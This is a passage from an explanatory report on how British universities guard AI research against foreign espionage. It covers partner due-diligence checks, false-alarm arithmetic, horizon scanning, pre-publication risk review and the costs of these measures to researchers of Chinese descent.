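Before the third payment, a registry search shows that a defence electronics group on the US Entity List has bought most of the software company. The office asks Lanhe whether the new owner will have any role in the laboratory. Lanhe doesn't reply within 30 days, so the university ends the contract and closes the project's server. The university has received £200,000 and takes legal advice about the part it hasn't spent. The code the research group has already published remains available to everyone, including the new owner.

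## What do partner checks catch, and what do they miss?

In the invented Lanhe case, the professor reported the project, most of the evidence was public, and the university could end the contract when Lanhe stopped answering. Real checks often lack at least one of these advantages, which makes them much less reliable.

### What the checks do well

Partner checks work best on facts that a partner has published or a government has listed. Many institutions are open about their military work because it brings them money and prestige at home.

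Sam Dunning, a critic of the universities who runs the research group UK-China Transparency, has given some of the best evidence that British controls have had an effect. He told MPs in June 2026 that universities such as Manchester and Imperial no longer join huge programmes with the Chinese military as a partner, according to the Business and Trade Committee's *China and the UK economy* (2026). But he was describing the whole British system, including the export licensing that led Imperial to close its two aerospace centres, so universities' own checks account for only part of the change.

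A check can also find an undeclared job, because the second employer's name tends to appear on papers and patents. The NIH cases show that hidden posts leave traces, but those cases began with allegations, so they don't show that routine screening would find such posts. Checks find legal problems more reliably, because once the office knows what a project involves, it can usually work out whether the code needs an export licence or the visitor needs clearance.

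Partner checks probably deter some careless deals, because an academic who expects questions about a funder may turn down a dubious offer. Nobody has measured this effect, and some academics may work with the funder anyway, without a contract.

Records from partner checks are useful even when a check finds nothing. A university that had recorded every funder's Chinese name could have searched for CGTRI within minutes of MI5's alert, while one that kept only signed contracts had to ask its academics whether CGTRI had funded them.

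### Could a university have spotted CGTRI?

CGTRI is a hard test for partner checks because it was an unlisted funder with more than one English name, and its money could support a project through an ordinary Chinese university. Suppose a diligent British research office had tried to find CGTRI's link to the Ministry of State Security (MSS) before 30 September 2026.

The office would first have needed to know about the collaboration, which is unlikely if it was a joint paper without a contract. A formal agreement would have named the Chinese university, but the university might have passed every search.

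The office's best opportunity was to check who was funding the professor. It could have asked for the grant letter or read the acknowledgements in the professor's earlier papers. Simpson and colleagues found papers naming the institute after the alert, but these reporters already knew which name mattered. A research officer reading the same papers a month earlier would have seen a dull-sounding institute among several funders.

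Looking up the institute would not have helped much. It is not on the Pentagon's 1286 list, and a search for one of its English names could miss papers that use another. An officer who found that it belonged to a state-owned conglomerate might reasonably have taken it for an industrial research body.

A specialist might have found more, as the BIETA case shows. Recorded Future linked BIETA, a Beijing institute, to the MSS using only open sources. Its address is beside or inside what is almost certainly the ministry's headquarters compound. One of its senior engineers won an MSS science prize in 1989, and it has trained students jointly with a university the ministry runs. The analysts found more than 20 people who had worked at BIETA and judged that at least three were almost certainly or very likely MSS personnel.

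That investigation needed more than 170 footnotes, many of them to Chinese-language pages. BIETA had existed since at least 1990, but no public report had examined it before October 2025. By then, academics at Deakin University in Australia and the State University of New York at Buffalo had written papers with its researchers. China's main natural science fund had also paid for some of BIETA's steganography research, so a quick look at its grants would have reassured a potential partner. CGTRI may not have left similar evidence, since MI5 says it hid its links.

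The office could also have asked the government's advisers in RCAT. They might have warned it privately if it had asked about CGTRI by name, depending on what MI5 knew by then, which MI5 has not disclosed. If the office had asked only about the Chinese university, RCAT would probably have answered only about the university.

So a diligent office had a fair chance of finding CGTRI's name but little chance of proving what it was. Wonkhe describes the affair as a sign of failings in information gathering and due diligence. That criticism is fair if a university never asked who was paying, but harsh if it asked and found only an obscure institute. The office could still have refused to share unpublished code until someone explained what the funder was. Applied consistently, that rule would also delay many harmless projects, because China has many obscure state institutes.

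### Blind spots that remain

An organisation can go on a list only after someone discovers its role and decides to publish it. In BIETA's case, the discovery alone took at least 35 years. Publication also warns the organisation, which can then fund research under a new name.

Governments can't publish all they know about covert funders, so a university may carry out every check correctly and still approve a partner that an intelligence officer would reject at once.

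Informal collaboration is probably the largest gap in partner checks. Dunning brought MPs a list of recent papers on subjects such as coordinating swarms of drones, each with one author at a British institution and another at a Chinese defence institution. Dunning called such papers "very easy to find" but did not say how many there were. Ben Moore, who spoke for universities at the same hearing, agreed that collaboration without university oversight was a "massive risk". Some universities now remind staff of the risks at monthly departmental meetings. Christopher Smith of the research funder UKRI said institutions find it hardest to know who is talking to whom while an idea is still forming.

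These accounts are compatible, because the papers Dunning was describing never reach a research office, unlike the partnerships Moore was describing. Some of the papers may also come from work that began before universities tightened their procedures. Smith suggested looking at the list again in a decade.

A check can also miss a person's past. This might happen with the short-term visitors in the Digital Science study if the check covered only their current American host.

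Partners can change after they pass a check, as the company in the Lanhe example did when a defence group bought it, and so can trusted colleagues. Walker-Munro's *Research security and the international collaboration dilemma* gives the example of Yunhai Li, a researcher at the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas. Officers arrested Li at an airport with nearly 90 gigabytes of unpublished research and medical data, and Li pleaded guilty in March 2026. Checks on outside partners do not cover employees. Graeme Stewart of Check Point told Muncaster that universities should also ask whether they would notice unusual movements of sensitive information. Noticing these might reveal a large copy before the person carrying it reaches the airport.

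### The arithmetic of rare cases

Even a good check produces mostly false alarms if harmful partnerships are rare. The proportion of false alarms depends heavily on the base rate, meaning the share of all partnerships that are harmful. Nobody knows the real figures, so those below are assumptions.

Suppose there are 10,000 partnerships, of which 20 are harmful, and a check flags 70% of the harmful ones and 5% of the rest. It catches 14 harmful partnerships and misses 6. It also raises 499 false alarms among the 9,980 harmless partnerships. Only 14 of the 513 flags are correct, or 2.7%.

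The check is still useful. A partnership picked at random has a 1 in 500 chance of being harmful. After a flag the chance rises to about 1 in 37, and after a clean result it falls to about 1 in 1,600. But a university that ended every flagged partnership would end about 36 harmless ones for each harmful one.

The obvious remedy is to add a second check. Suppose it is as accurate as the first and its errors are independent of the first's. The university could act only when both checks flag a partnership, or when either does.

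| When the university acts | Harmful caught | Harmful missed | False alarms | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One check flags the partnership | 14 | 6 | 499 | 2.7% |
| Both checks flag it | about 10 | about 10 | about 25 | 28% |
| Either check flags it | about 18 | about 2 | about 973 | 1.8% |

Requiring both flags cuts the number of flagged partnerships from 513 to about 35, but the university then misses half of the harmful ones. Acting on either flag catches nearly all of the harmful partnerships but almost doubles the false alarms. Which rule is better depends on what a flag leads to. A university can tolerate many false alarms if a flag leads only to a few questions, but it should want much stronger evidence before ending a partnership or someone's job.

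A second check is more useful when it is independent of the first. Two software products that search the same lists will both miss CGTRI, and both may confuse the same two people called Zhang Wei, so buying the second adds very little. A subject expert who examines what the partner wants built, or an intelligence service with its own information, is more likely to notice something the software missed.

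Reducing false alarms raises the share of flags that are correct more than catching extra cases does. If a single check caught all 20 harmful partnerships but still flagged 5% of the others, 3.9% of its flags would be correct. If it caught only 14 but flagged 1% of the others, that share would be about 12%.

The assumed base rate matters even more. About 22% of the flags from one check would be correct if 200 of 10,000 partnerships were harmful, but only about 0.3% would be if 2 were. The public evidence can't rule out either base rate.

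### Staff time and fairness

Someone has to follow up every flag. If each of the 513 took two working days, the work would occupy nearly five people for a year. The harder problem is that staff would get little experience with correct flags. If the 10,000 partnerships all began in one year and were spread evenly across 155 institutions, roughly the number RCAT has advised, each institution would get three or four flags a year and a correct one about once every 11 years.

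Research officers in that position could spend much of a career clearing innocent people. They would get little practice at recognising a real case and might start dismissing flags out of habit. That is a reason to pool difficult cases among a few specialists. Moore told MPs that dedicated government funding in Canada had let universities hire Mandarin-speaking investigators who can trace a subsidiary's owner and then that owner's owner. British teams are smaller and struggle to do this for many partners.

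False alarms are also more likely for some researchers than others. Two common warning signs, a past post at a listed university and a scholarship from the Chinese government, mostly affect Chinese researchers. Suppose 2,000 of the 10,000 partnerships involved China and produced four-fifths of the false alarms. The checks would then wrongly flag about one in five of the harmless partnerships with China, compared with about one in 80 of the other harmless ones.

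Nationality is a particularly poor warning sign. Dunning told MPs that Chinese nationals now outnumber British ones among science and engineering postgraduates at five leading British universities. A rule based on nationality would therefore flag thousands of students and provide almost no information about any of them. Dunning also estimated that at least 1,000 members of the Chinese Communist Party probably work for British universities, and proposed that they declare their membership as a possible conflict of interest, but did not want universities to dismiss them. If offices treated each declaration as a security flag, they would create about twice as many flags as the example check.

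A fairer office tells people what it has found and lets them explain, as the British university did with Lanhe's director. According to Walker-Munro, Germany has created security ethics committees modelled on those that review human and animal experiments. A committee can weigh a project's scientific value against its risks, a judgment that a single security officer may not be able to make.

### A shared repository of decisions

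In 2025 CETaS proposed that universities pool what their checks find. ITPro reports that a central repository would document risks and decisions on AI research, overseen by a trusted organisation such as Universities UK or UKRI. An office checking Lanhe could then see that another university had already asked about the communications institute and received no documents.

The repository would help most with patterns that no single university can see. One unexplained mention of CGTRI looks like a minor gap in the paperwork. If 15 universities had each recorded the same name on projects about hidden data, someone might have asked the government about it much sooner. But the offices would have had to notice the name first, and the repository would contain nothing about collaborations they never examined.

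Shared records also spread mistakes. If one office wrongly attributed missile papers to a student, universities across the country might reject that student without checking for themselves. Shared approvals can lead to the opposite mistake. A busy office may treat another university's decision as proof that a partner is safe, so ten approvals could all rest on one search.

A repository that included individuals would raise serious privacy and defamation problems, and it would be an attractive target for foreign intelligence services. The safest version would probably cover only organisations, store the evidence and its date with each decision, and let the organisations correct errors. Universities would still have to reveal potential partnerships to their competitors, which some may refuse to do.

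### A national record of overseas funding

Britain has no national database of international research collaborations, Wonkhe notes. Section 9 of the Higher Education (Freedom of Speech) Act 2023 would require the Office for Students to monitor overseas funding that could affect free speech. The section is not in force and does not deal with espionage, but Wonkhe suggests that such information would have been useful after the CGTRI alert. The Record reported that the government had considered making university funding more transparent.

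With a national record, officials could spot a funder that pays several universities amounts too small to attract attention individually. They could also search for a newly exposed organisation without writing to every vice-chancellor.

CGTRI shows the main weakness of this proposal. The record would name only the Chinese university that passed the money on, and it would show nothing if the British academic contributed only time. A useful system would therefore have to include the grants that foreign co-authors bring to joint work, which British universities often don't know about.

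Officials could close part of this gap more cheaply by searching the acknowledgements in published papers for every known version of a funder's name. This would find some of the money that never reached Britain, but only after the research was finished. It would also miss projects that produced no paper and papers that did not name the funder.

Reporting also takes time. Smith warned MPs that burdensome regulation could slow decisions that universities already consider too slow. A high reporting threshold would reduce the work but exclude small grants, and a small grant may be enough to pay for a few months of a specialist's time.

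### Faster release of intelligence

Of these proposals, only publishing MI5's conclusions earlier would have directly told universities what CGTRI was. CETaS recommended regular advice on which foreign institutions are high risk, according to DIGIT's *UK’s AI Research Ecosystem Needs Heightened Security, Report Finds*. It also requested case studies, which the National Protective Security Authority would have to declassify and provide, according to UKAuthority's *Alan Turing Institute warns of security risk to AI research*.

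Universities want the case studies partly to persuade their own staff. Moore said that star academics who have brought in millions of pounds ask for real examples of collaborations that went wrong, and that universities can offer only anonymised, hypothetical American cases. Universities had asked the government for British examples, even anonymised ones, but had received none by June 2026. The CGTRI alert gave them a real name three months later but did not describe what happened on any project.

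Publishing a name can expose an informant or show the MSS which of its funding routes MI5 has discovered. It also ends MI5's chance to watch the operation secretly. A public accusation can harm academics who acted in good faith, and the accused organisation can't challenge evidence it hasn't seen. If MI5 published names on weaker evidence to move faster, it would make more mistakes, and universities might take its next alert less seriously.

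The government could instead warn research offices in confidence. That would protect sources better, but an officer who can't explain a refusal will struggle to convince a professor. Wonkhe also suspects that earlier private warnings had not worked well enough. A reasonable compromise would be to publish the names an organisation uses and the type of research it seeks, but keep secret how it was discovered. The alert largely did this. Outsiders can't judge how much sooner MI5 could have issued it.

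### Borrowing from anti-money-laundering rules

Walker-Munro proposes copying the way countries cooperate against money laundering. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an international body, sets minimum standards for how governments and banks should prevent money laundering. Members review one another's systems, and countries that fall short can be put on a grey or black list to warn others to be careful with payments from them. Countries cooperate this way without a binding treaty and keep control of their own laws.

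The reviewers would assess whether each country adequately protects its research institutions. A British group that shares code with a French university depends on French security, but Walker-Munro notes that trusted countries currently have no way to assess one another's protections. Peer review could also help governments learn which methods work.

Walker-Munro acknowledges several difficulties. Countries use different terms and face different risks, so research that is sensitive in Canada may not be sensitive in Belgium. Tighter rules can lead to unfair discrimination against researchers from particular countries, and the secrecy of national security work conflicts with academic openness. Walker-Munro therefore wants countries to agree on definitions first, but would not require them to adopt identical rules.

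The comparison with banking is also imperfect. A payment leaves a record with an amount, a sender and a recipient, and a bank can refuse to make it, but two researchers can exchange a valuable idea over coffee without creating any record. Banks must also identify the real owners of their corporate customers, much as a university tries to identify a partner's ultimate funder, but a university cannot make a Chinese state institute reveal where its money comes from.

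Banks also report very large numbers of suspicious transactions, most of which never lead to a conviction. If a country's rating depended on how many partnerships its universities flagged or ended, the universities would have reason to flag and end harmless ones. A grey list could also cut off scientists in poorer countries whose universities can't afford the required checks.

Reviewers could avoid some of this by giving several research offices the same invented partners, some harmless and some with a concealed military owner, and counting how many concealed owners each office found and how many harmless partners it wrongly flagged. This would be easier than counting real spies, and it would replace the assumed 70% and 5% with measured figures. It would not give the base rate, and an office that knew it was being tested would probably search harder than usual.

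## What can horizon scanning foresee?

Horizon scanning looks for changes that have not yet reached the lists and written warnings used in partner checks, such as a new way of approaching academics or a research topic that armies are starting to take an interest in. It can give an earlier warning than a partner check, but a much less specific one.

### From a question to an action

A scan starts with a question narrow enough to answer. If staff ask "Which of our audio projects could become useful to an intelligence service within two years?", they know what to read and when to stop, whereas "What threatens our AI research?" sets no limit on the reading. British civil servants call this the scoping question, a term used in the Government Office for Science's *The Futures Toolkit*.

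Staff then collect weak signals, which are early and ambiguous signs of change, such as an unfamiliar institute in a paper's list of funders or a workshop on an odd subject at a military university. Government analysts monitor politics, economics and other areas as well as technology, according to the Government Analysis Function's *Horizon scanning and futures thinking tools for government analysts*. *Weak signals and trend analysis* (2025) describes an exercise in which Defra, Britain's environment department, deliberately looked outside its remit. An AI group also has reason to look beyond its field, because a new limit on chip exports can change what a foreign state wants from the group even if its research stays the same.

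Most signals turn out to mean nothing. Staff discard the unreliable and irrelevant ones, then judge how likely each of the others is to matter and how much harm it could do. Someone takes responsibility for an action and sets a date to look again. An invented university might end up with this:

| Signal | Likelihood that it matters within two years | Possible harm | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several new foreign grants for hiding data in audio | Medium | High | Ask who funds every partner on this subject |
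| False invitations to AI policy committees | High | Medium | Train staff who advise the government |
| One paper on an unusual kind of AI chip | Low | High | Look again in six months |

Published scans often explain the sorting step badly. *A scoping review of horizon scanning approaches* (O'Connor, Eastaugh and colleagues, 2025) looked for studies in any field that had used horizon scanning to find new research methods. From 727 records it found five, all in environmental and earth sciences. None clearly reported how signals were selected, so readers can't tell whether a missing signal was overlooked or discarded.

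Horizon scanning is better established in medicine, where health agencies use it to spot drugs before they reach the market. A drug spends years in clinical trials that companies register publicly, so the agencies know where to look. AI has no such pipeline, and a new training method can go from one group's idea to worldwide use within months.

### Threats and sensitive topics

Scanning for threats means looking for new tactics, new front organisations and changes in a state's technology plans. Sources include security alerts, reports by companies such as Proofpoint and routine news summaries, such as the monthly one that Ukraine's National Security and Defense Council (NSDC) helps produce. *A Roundup of Artificial Intelligence Developments in April 2026* (NSDC of Ukraine, 2026) describes competition spreading from models and computing power to energy, chip manufacturing and space infrastructure.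 A university might conclude that its chip design group should now get the same briefings as its language model group.

Scanning for sensitivity tries to identify which AI topics will soon matter to armies or spies. One approach is to ask the people who would use the technology. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) surveyed more than 100 national security practitioners about AI in military, cyber and intelligence work and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Practitioners know what they need but may not know what is becoming possible, whereas researchers usually have the opposite problem.

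Topics can also become sensitive when combined. NTI (2026), an American organisation that works to reduce nuclear and biological threats, publishes a recurring scan of AI and biology. In the second edition, it found that advances that looked small individually could have a significant combined effect. Tools for designing proteins had improved, and AI agents that write and run code had made computational biology available to many more people. A computer science group that builds such an agent may therefore need advice on biological risks even if it has never studied biology.

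A university's security staff can do much of the threat scanning, but they need researchers to judge sensitivity.

### How scanners gather evidence

In the Delphi method, a panel of experts answers the same questions in several rounds. For example, the organiser might ask how likely it is that AI will be able to steer 100 drones without radio contact by 2028. Each expert privately gives a probability and a reason. The organiser sends everyone the range of answers and the reasons, without names, and the experts can then revise their estimates. Anonymity makes it harder for a famous professor to sway the others, but it doesn't correct a mistake that the whole panel shares because everyone has read the same papers.

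Less formal panels have that weakness too. In *CETaS Outlook*, Stockwell, Lloyd and Janjeva (2026) drew on quarterly meetings between CETaS and partners in government and industry, and expected AI to become more autonomous and more embedded in the physical world. Big Innovation Centre's *AI Horizon Scanning* (2026) reports that experts at a British evidence session expected much the same. The agreement is mildly reassuring, but both groups may have been listening to the same people.

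It can be more useful to ask experts what is holding AI back. The AI Security Institute's *Mapping the limitations of current AI systems* (2025) draws on interviews about the barriers to developing AI that could automate most cognitive labour. Each barrier gives scanners something specific to watch, and they can review the related topics when it is overcome.

Publication analysis uses software to group thousands of papers by subject and measure which subjects are growing. Researchers at Lancaster University identified more than 9,100 sources on AI security published since 2020 and looked for gaps. The gaps included ways to verify that nobody has tampered with training data, according to the university's *Lancaster researchers identify ‘blind spots’ in AI security research*. Publication analysis could also show that authors from military universities are moving into a field.

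A halt in publication can also be a signal. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission. He correctly inferred that they were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin.

Patents show what an owner hopes to sell or build more clearly than papers do. But patent offices usually publish applications 18 months after filing, which is a long time in AI, and governments can keep military ones secret.

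Foreign funding calls appear before the papers they lead to. China's main natural science fund publishes an annual guide to the projects it wants. An analyst who reads Chinese can compare it with the previous year's and notice, for example, that a call about detecting hidden data now also covers ways to resist detection. The change might reflect an intelligence need or ordinary academic fashion. Military funders publish less, so the calls that matter most may not be public.

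Scenarios describe several possible futures in detail. The Government Office for Science made its first set in 2023, consulting more than 70 experts and choosing five major uncertainties, including AI's capability and access to it. It gave each uncertainty two extreme outcomes, which produced 32 combinations. The team removed those that were self-contradictory or seemed implausible, and the experts voted for the five most varied and informative of the remaining 13. The office's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) updates that set and deliberately gives no likelihoods.

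A research institute can use scenarios to test its plans. In "Open Frontier", progress slows and capable models are widely available to download, so guarding an ordinary model's weights achieves little. In "Take-Off", AI outperforms experts at nearly all cognitive tasks and countries race each other, so an institute with access to unreleased systems could become a major target. A separate server for sensitive work would be useful in "Take-Off" and cheap enough not to regret in "Open Frontier". Security officials and researchers can work through such scenarios together in a day, as about 30 people did at a March 2025 workshop in Ottawa described in CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios*.

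### CETaS's 15 approaches

In April 2026 CETaS published a study of 15 emerging approaches that might follow today's AI methods, including new model designs, training methods and types of hardware. According to *UK urged to broaden AI strategy beyond scaling race* (Horton, 2026), the researchers assessed how each approach could overcome current limits in performance, reliability, adaptability and originality. The article does not explain how they chose the 15.

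CETaS concluded that progress would probably come from combining approaches, particularly in tool use, system design and the training that follows a model's initial training. A list of separate topics is therefore less useful for security, because two projects that look harmless may matter only when combined. CETaS also warned that the success of current methods could hide the potential of newer ones. Engineers have spent years improving current methods, so a promising new one can look poor in early comparisons.

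The study assessed how much each approach might improve AI, not whether a foreign state would want to get it from a university. A type of hardware that offers American companies little might be very valuable to a country that can't buy Nvidia's best chips. A way for models to keep learning after training might help a drone cope with jamming, and a small academic group could work on it without a supercomputer. To turn the 15 approaches into a list of sensitive research, someone would have to work out which states lack each one, what they could do with it, and how much a university group knows beyond what it publishes.

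CETaS recommended a permanent multidisciplinary team to assess AI for national security, and more secure ways for the government, leading AI companies and trusted partners to share information. It also called for deeper technical skills, protected environments for testing advanced AI, shared access to new hardware and faster adoption of AI. The permanent team is the most relevant to research security because a single report can't keep up with the field. CETaS expects laboratories to pursue more ideas at once as AI research is automated, which would give scanners more material to review in less time.

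### A classified map of AI research

CETaS's 2025 report made 13 recommendations, including that the government make a classified map of AI research in higher education, according to TechRadar's *Nation-state threats are targeting UK AI research*. A useful map would show which groups work on which subjects, what sensitive data and computing they have, and who their foreign partners are.

If MI5 learned that a foreign service wanted a better way to hide data in video, officials with a good map of British research could find the dozen groups with that expertise and warn them within a day. Without a map, they might write to every vice-chancellor and hope the message reached the right laboratories. RUSI (2025) found that people who work in British science and technology poorly understand the country's assets, gaps and risks, which suggests that such a map is needed.

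Each fact on the map might be public, but together they would show a foreign service whom to approach. That is a good reason to classify the map, but most academics and research officers would then be unable to read it or correct mistakes. The government already plans to share some scanning results with civil servants through GOSInsights, a web application described in the Government Office for Science's *Futures, Foresight and Emerging Technologies*. If the map were classified, officials could show each university its own entries once or twice a year and ask for corrections, but they would still miss projects begun since the last update.

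### Risk assessment before publication

CETaS also wanted institutions to assess the risks of AI research before publishing it, according to ITPro. UKAuthority described a proposal to standardise these assessments across major AI journals and publishers. Research-intensive universities would set up scrutiny committees to help with them. A committee might ask a research group to leave out a data file, delay releasing code until a vulnerability is fixed, or describe a method without the settings that make it work.

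Journals are a poor place for this check because AI researchers usually post their papers on arXiv, a free online archive, before peer review is finished. By the time a journal's assessor found a problem, anyone in the world could have downloaded the paper.

Researchers submitted more than 40,000 papers a month to arXiv in autumn 2026, across all its subjects. Spending half an hour on each would take 20,000 hours a month, the work of about 133 full-time assessors. If a third of the papers concern AI and 5% of those come from Britain, a British scheme would cover about 670 papers a month, which two or three people could assess at the same rate. However, half an hour is too short to think hard about a difficult paper.

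So Britain could run a quick check on its own AI papers. The bigger problem is that, on these assumptions, 95% of the world's AI papers would be published without that check. Holding back a British paper protects a method only if no other group is about to publish it, and in a crowded field another group often is. In that case, the British group would lose the credit and the foreign state would get the method from the other group's paper.

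The check makes more sense for work that others would struggle to repeat, such as a study of secret government data or a newly discovered weakness in a widely used system. A university could ask every group two or three screening questions and send only such work to the committee. It should ask them when the project starts, because foreign co-authors will have seen everything by the time there is a draft. A broader ban could also attract attention if British groups suddenly stopped publishing on one subject, as Flyorov's story shows.

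Assessors also have to predict misuse, which people do badly. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 because it feared that people would use it to produce deceptive text. It released the model that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The caution was reasonable at the time, but anyone can now run far stronger models on a laptop.

### How accurate are expert forecasts?

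From the 1980s to 2003, the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected about 28,000 forecasts from 284 experts on politics and economics. On average the experts did little better than chance, and worse than simple rules that extended recent trends. In later tournaments funded by American intelligence, Tetlock's team got much better results by training forecasters, putting them in teams and combining their estimates. The tournament questions were precisely worded and mostly closed within about a year. Horizon scanners often ask vaguer questions about more distant events, so they can't assume the same accuracy.

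Forecasters have often underestimated AI. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, experts gave AI an 8.6% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Forecasters with excellent records on other subjects gave it 2.3%. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, the combined forecast was a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047, 13 years earlier than in a similar survey the year before.

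Experts have also expected too much. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would do better within five years. Five years later, hospitals were still short of radiologists. Hinton was predicting how fast a profession would change as well as how fast AI would improve. Analysts scanning for military uses likewise have to predict how fast armies will adopt AI, because a method may work in a laboratory years before an army buys it.

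Evidence about government scanning is patchier. *How not to build an AI Institute* (Muffett, 2025) quotes a Tony Blair Institute report which argued that industry figures had foreseen some advances in AI while government channels had missed where the field was heading. The think tank had its own plans for the state's role in AI, including the national laboratory proposed in its *New National Purpose*. Its claim is a policy argument and doesn't measure how often officials were right.

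In 2024 the UK Covid-19 Inquiry concluded that Britain had prepared for the wrong pandemic. Officials had correctly ranked a pandemic among the gravest risks, but they planned for influenza. In its 2017 risk register, the government suggested that an emerging disease other than influenza might kill up to 100 people. Horizon scanners in research security could easily make the same kind of mistake, by correctly expecting a state to seek AI knowledge but preparing for the wrong method or subject.

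### How quickly a list of topics ages

The Government Office for Science made its first AI scenarios in 2023 and published them in April 2025. It replaced them in June 2026 because the field had "changed profoundly". It renamed the scenario most pessimistic about progress from "AI Disappoints" to "Slow Burn" because it no longer thought AI was likely to disappoint conclusively.

The new edition cites measurements by METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems. In March 2024 the best models could complete software tasks of about four minutes with a success rate of around 50%. By February 2026 the best could complete 12-hour tasks at the same success rate, a 180-fold increase in 23 months, or a doubling roughly every three months. The figures cover only software, but they show how much can change before an official list of sensitive fields is next reviewed.

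Someone writing such a list in early 2024 might reasonably have left out AI agents that write code. In 2025, Anthropic reported a Chinese cyber espionage campaign in which AI had automated 80–90% of the work.

Topics also stop being sensitive. The Government Office for Science cites an estimate that downloadable models now match new closed ones after about three months. Once anyone can download an ability, a university gains little by withholding it from a foreign partner, although the partner may still want the know-how behind it.

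The main uncertainties lasted better than the scenarios. When the office reviewed its original five, it decided they still captured the important questions, and mostly reworded or rearranged them. This suggests that a list will last longer if it names abilities, such as "finding unknown flaws in software without human help", instead of the techniques that currently provide them. Officials could also review an entry whenever tests show a large change. The AI Security Institute already tests leading models, and in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* the government described its first report on the results as "not a prediction about the future". Testing what a model can do today is more dependable than forecasting, and it may reveal changes early enough for officials to decide when to revise a list.

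### Decisions that scanning can improve

Scanning can help a university decide which partnerships to check more closely. In the earlier example, 20 of 10,000 partnerships were harmful, and only 2.7% of the flags from a single check were correct. Suppose a scan identifies 1,000 partnerships on sensitive subjects, including 10 of the harmful ones. The same check would then raise 57 flags, of which 7, or about 12%, would be correct. Staff would investigate far fewer innocent people, but they would miss the other 10 harmful partnerships unless they kept a lighter check on everyone outside the group. If the scan identified the wrong subjects and the 1,000 partnerships included only two harmful ones, the flags would be no more accurate than before.

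Horizon scanning can also help a university decide whom to train. After Proofpoint described the fake invitations sent to AI policy experts, a university could have briefed the few academics who advise the government instead of sending another general warning to thousands of staff.

The case of BIETA, the Beijing institute that Recorded Future linked to the MSS in October 2025, shows both the value of scanning and its limit. A university that read the report could have asked that month who was funding each of its partnerships on steganography. It might then have come across CGTRI's name almost a year before MI5's alert about that institute.

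A scan would not have revealed what CGTRI was. Scans describe subjects, methods and groups of partners, and even among the 1,000 partnerships in the example, 99 in every 100 are harmless. An intelligence service that wants to stay hidden will make its front organisation look like the harmless partners, so identifying it requires evidence about that organisation's money, staff and instructions.

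## What do the safeguards cost, and who pays?

Partner checks and horizon scanning take money and staff time. They also delay or stop some work that would have harmed nobody, and they frighten some researchers. Universities and individual scientists bear most of this burden, while the whole country benefits when a check prevents a leak.

### Delayed and abandoned research

In November 2026 the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee found that Britain's research security system "lacks agility and speed". As a result, cautious universities give up "potentially valuable" collaborations, Times Higher Education reported. The committee wants the government to put more resources into research security to keep sensitive technology from China, but warns that its approach is "not cost free".

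Ben Moore described one lost project in the Business and Trade Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026). Large British companies were sponsoring university research that depended on two Chinese doctoral students, who apparently had expertise that nobody else had. Officials took more than six months to decide whether the university could recruit them, and the partner withdrew. Moore said universities do not mind a refusal if it is quick and based on evidence. He blamed the delays on a shortage of scientific experts in government.

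The Russell Group, which represents 24 research-intensive universities, told the committee in writing that slow visa clearance had driven large companies out of joint projects. It also said that the accumulated paperwork deters some academics from working with China, even when nobody has judged the work risky. Moore has been the group's head of international policy, so Moore's account and the group's are not independent, and neither includes a count of lost projects.

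A refusal can waste research too. Some universities report that after the government blocks a Chinese investor, the technology goes unused because no British investor replaces them. The Russell Group wants ministers to consider funding such work. That would make sense for a technology with a clear public use, but a lack of British investors may mean that the technology was not worth much.

Researchers at the University of Manchester studied how academics have reacted to tighter research security. The Manchester Institute of Innovation Research's *Building resilience in international research collaboration* describes a plan by Andrew James, Cornelia Lawson and Xiuqin Li to use publication records to identify UK academics who collaborate internationally, survey them on a large scale and interview some in depth. In September 2026, Times Higher Education's *Tighter research security has ‘chilling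 effect’ on collaboration* reported that the academics criticised the tighter measures and that the measures can discourage collaboration.

A survey that finds academics through publication records would miss those who gave up before finishing their first joint paper. It might also attract more answers from people annoyed by the rules. Some of the discouraged projects may be ones the rules were meant to discourage. Measuring the real loss would require finding out which projects academics dropped and why.

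Delays can do more harm to AI research than to research in many other fields. About a quarter of Britain's AI research collaborations are with China, according to British Council figures in Times Higher Education's *Quarter of UK’s AI research collaborations done with China*.

### Fear among scientists of Chinese descent

The best evidence of harm to people comes from the United States, where the China Initiative led to few convictions of academics but caused a great deal of anxiety. *Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2022; published in PNAS in 2023) surveyed 1,304 researchers of Chinese descent at US universities between December 2021 and March 2022.

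| What respondents reported | Share |
|---|---|
| Did not feel safe as an academic researcher | 72% |
| Worried about collaborating with China | 65% |
| Had thought about leaving the United States | 61% |
| Wanted to avoid applying for federal grants (of those who had held one) | 45% |
| Were afraid to conduct research | 42% |

Of the 445 respondents who wanted to avoid federal grants, 84% feared legal liability for mistakes on disclosure forms, and 66% worried that working with Chinese colleagues would put them under suspicion. Still, 89% of all respondents wanted to contribute to American leadership in science.

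The percentages probably overstate the fear. Xie and colleagues ran the survey for the Asian American Scholar Forum, a group that formed in response to the prosecution of Gang Chen. No national list of such scientists exists, so they could not draw a random sample, and they warn that the likely biases exaggerate the Initiative's effect. Two similar surveys gave consistent results but may share the same biases. Research security was also only one cause of the fear. Respondents cited anti-Asian violence (65%) almost as often as government investigations (67%) as a reason for feeling unsafe.

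Xie and colleagues also used the affiliations on 2.3 million papers to estimate how many scientists of Chinese origin actually moved back to China each year. By 2018 the number of junior scientists returning was already four to five times its 2005–2010 level, as China offered better posts and more research money. Growth then sped up, and in 2021 the number was five to six times the 2005–2010 level, except in the life sciences. The Initiative may explain the acceleration, but not the growth before 2018. The scientists who returned were still a very small share of those working in America.

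### The effect on scientific output

*The impact of US–China tensions on US science* (Jia, Roberts and colleagues, 2024), also in PNAS, measured what American life scientists published before and after the NIH began investigating undisclosed foreign ties in 2018, so it doesn't rely on how they said they felt.

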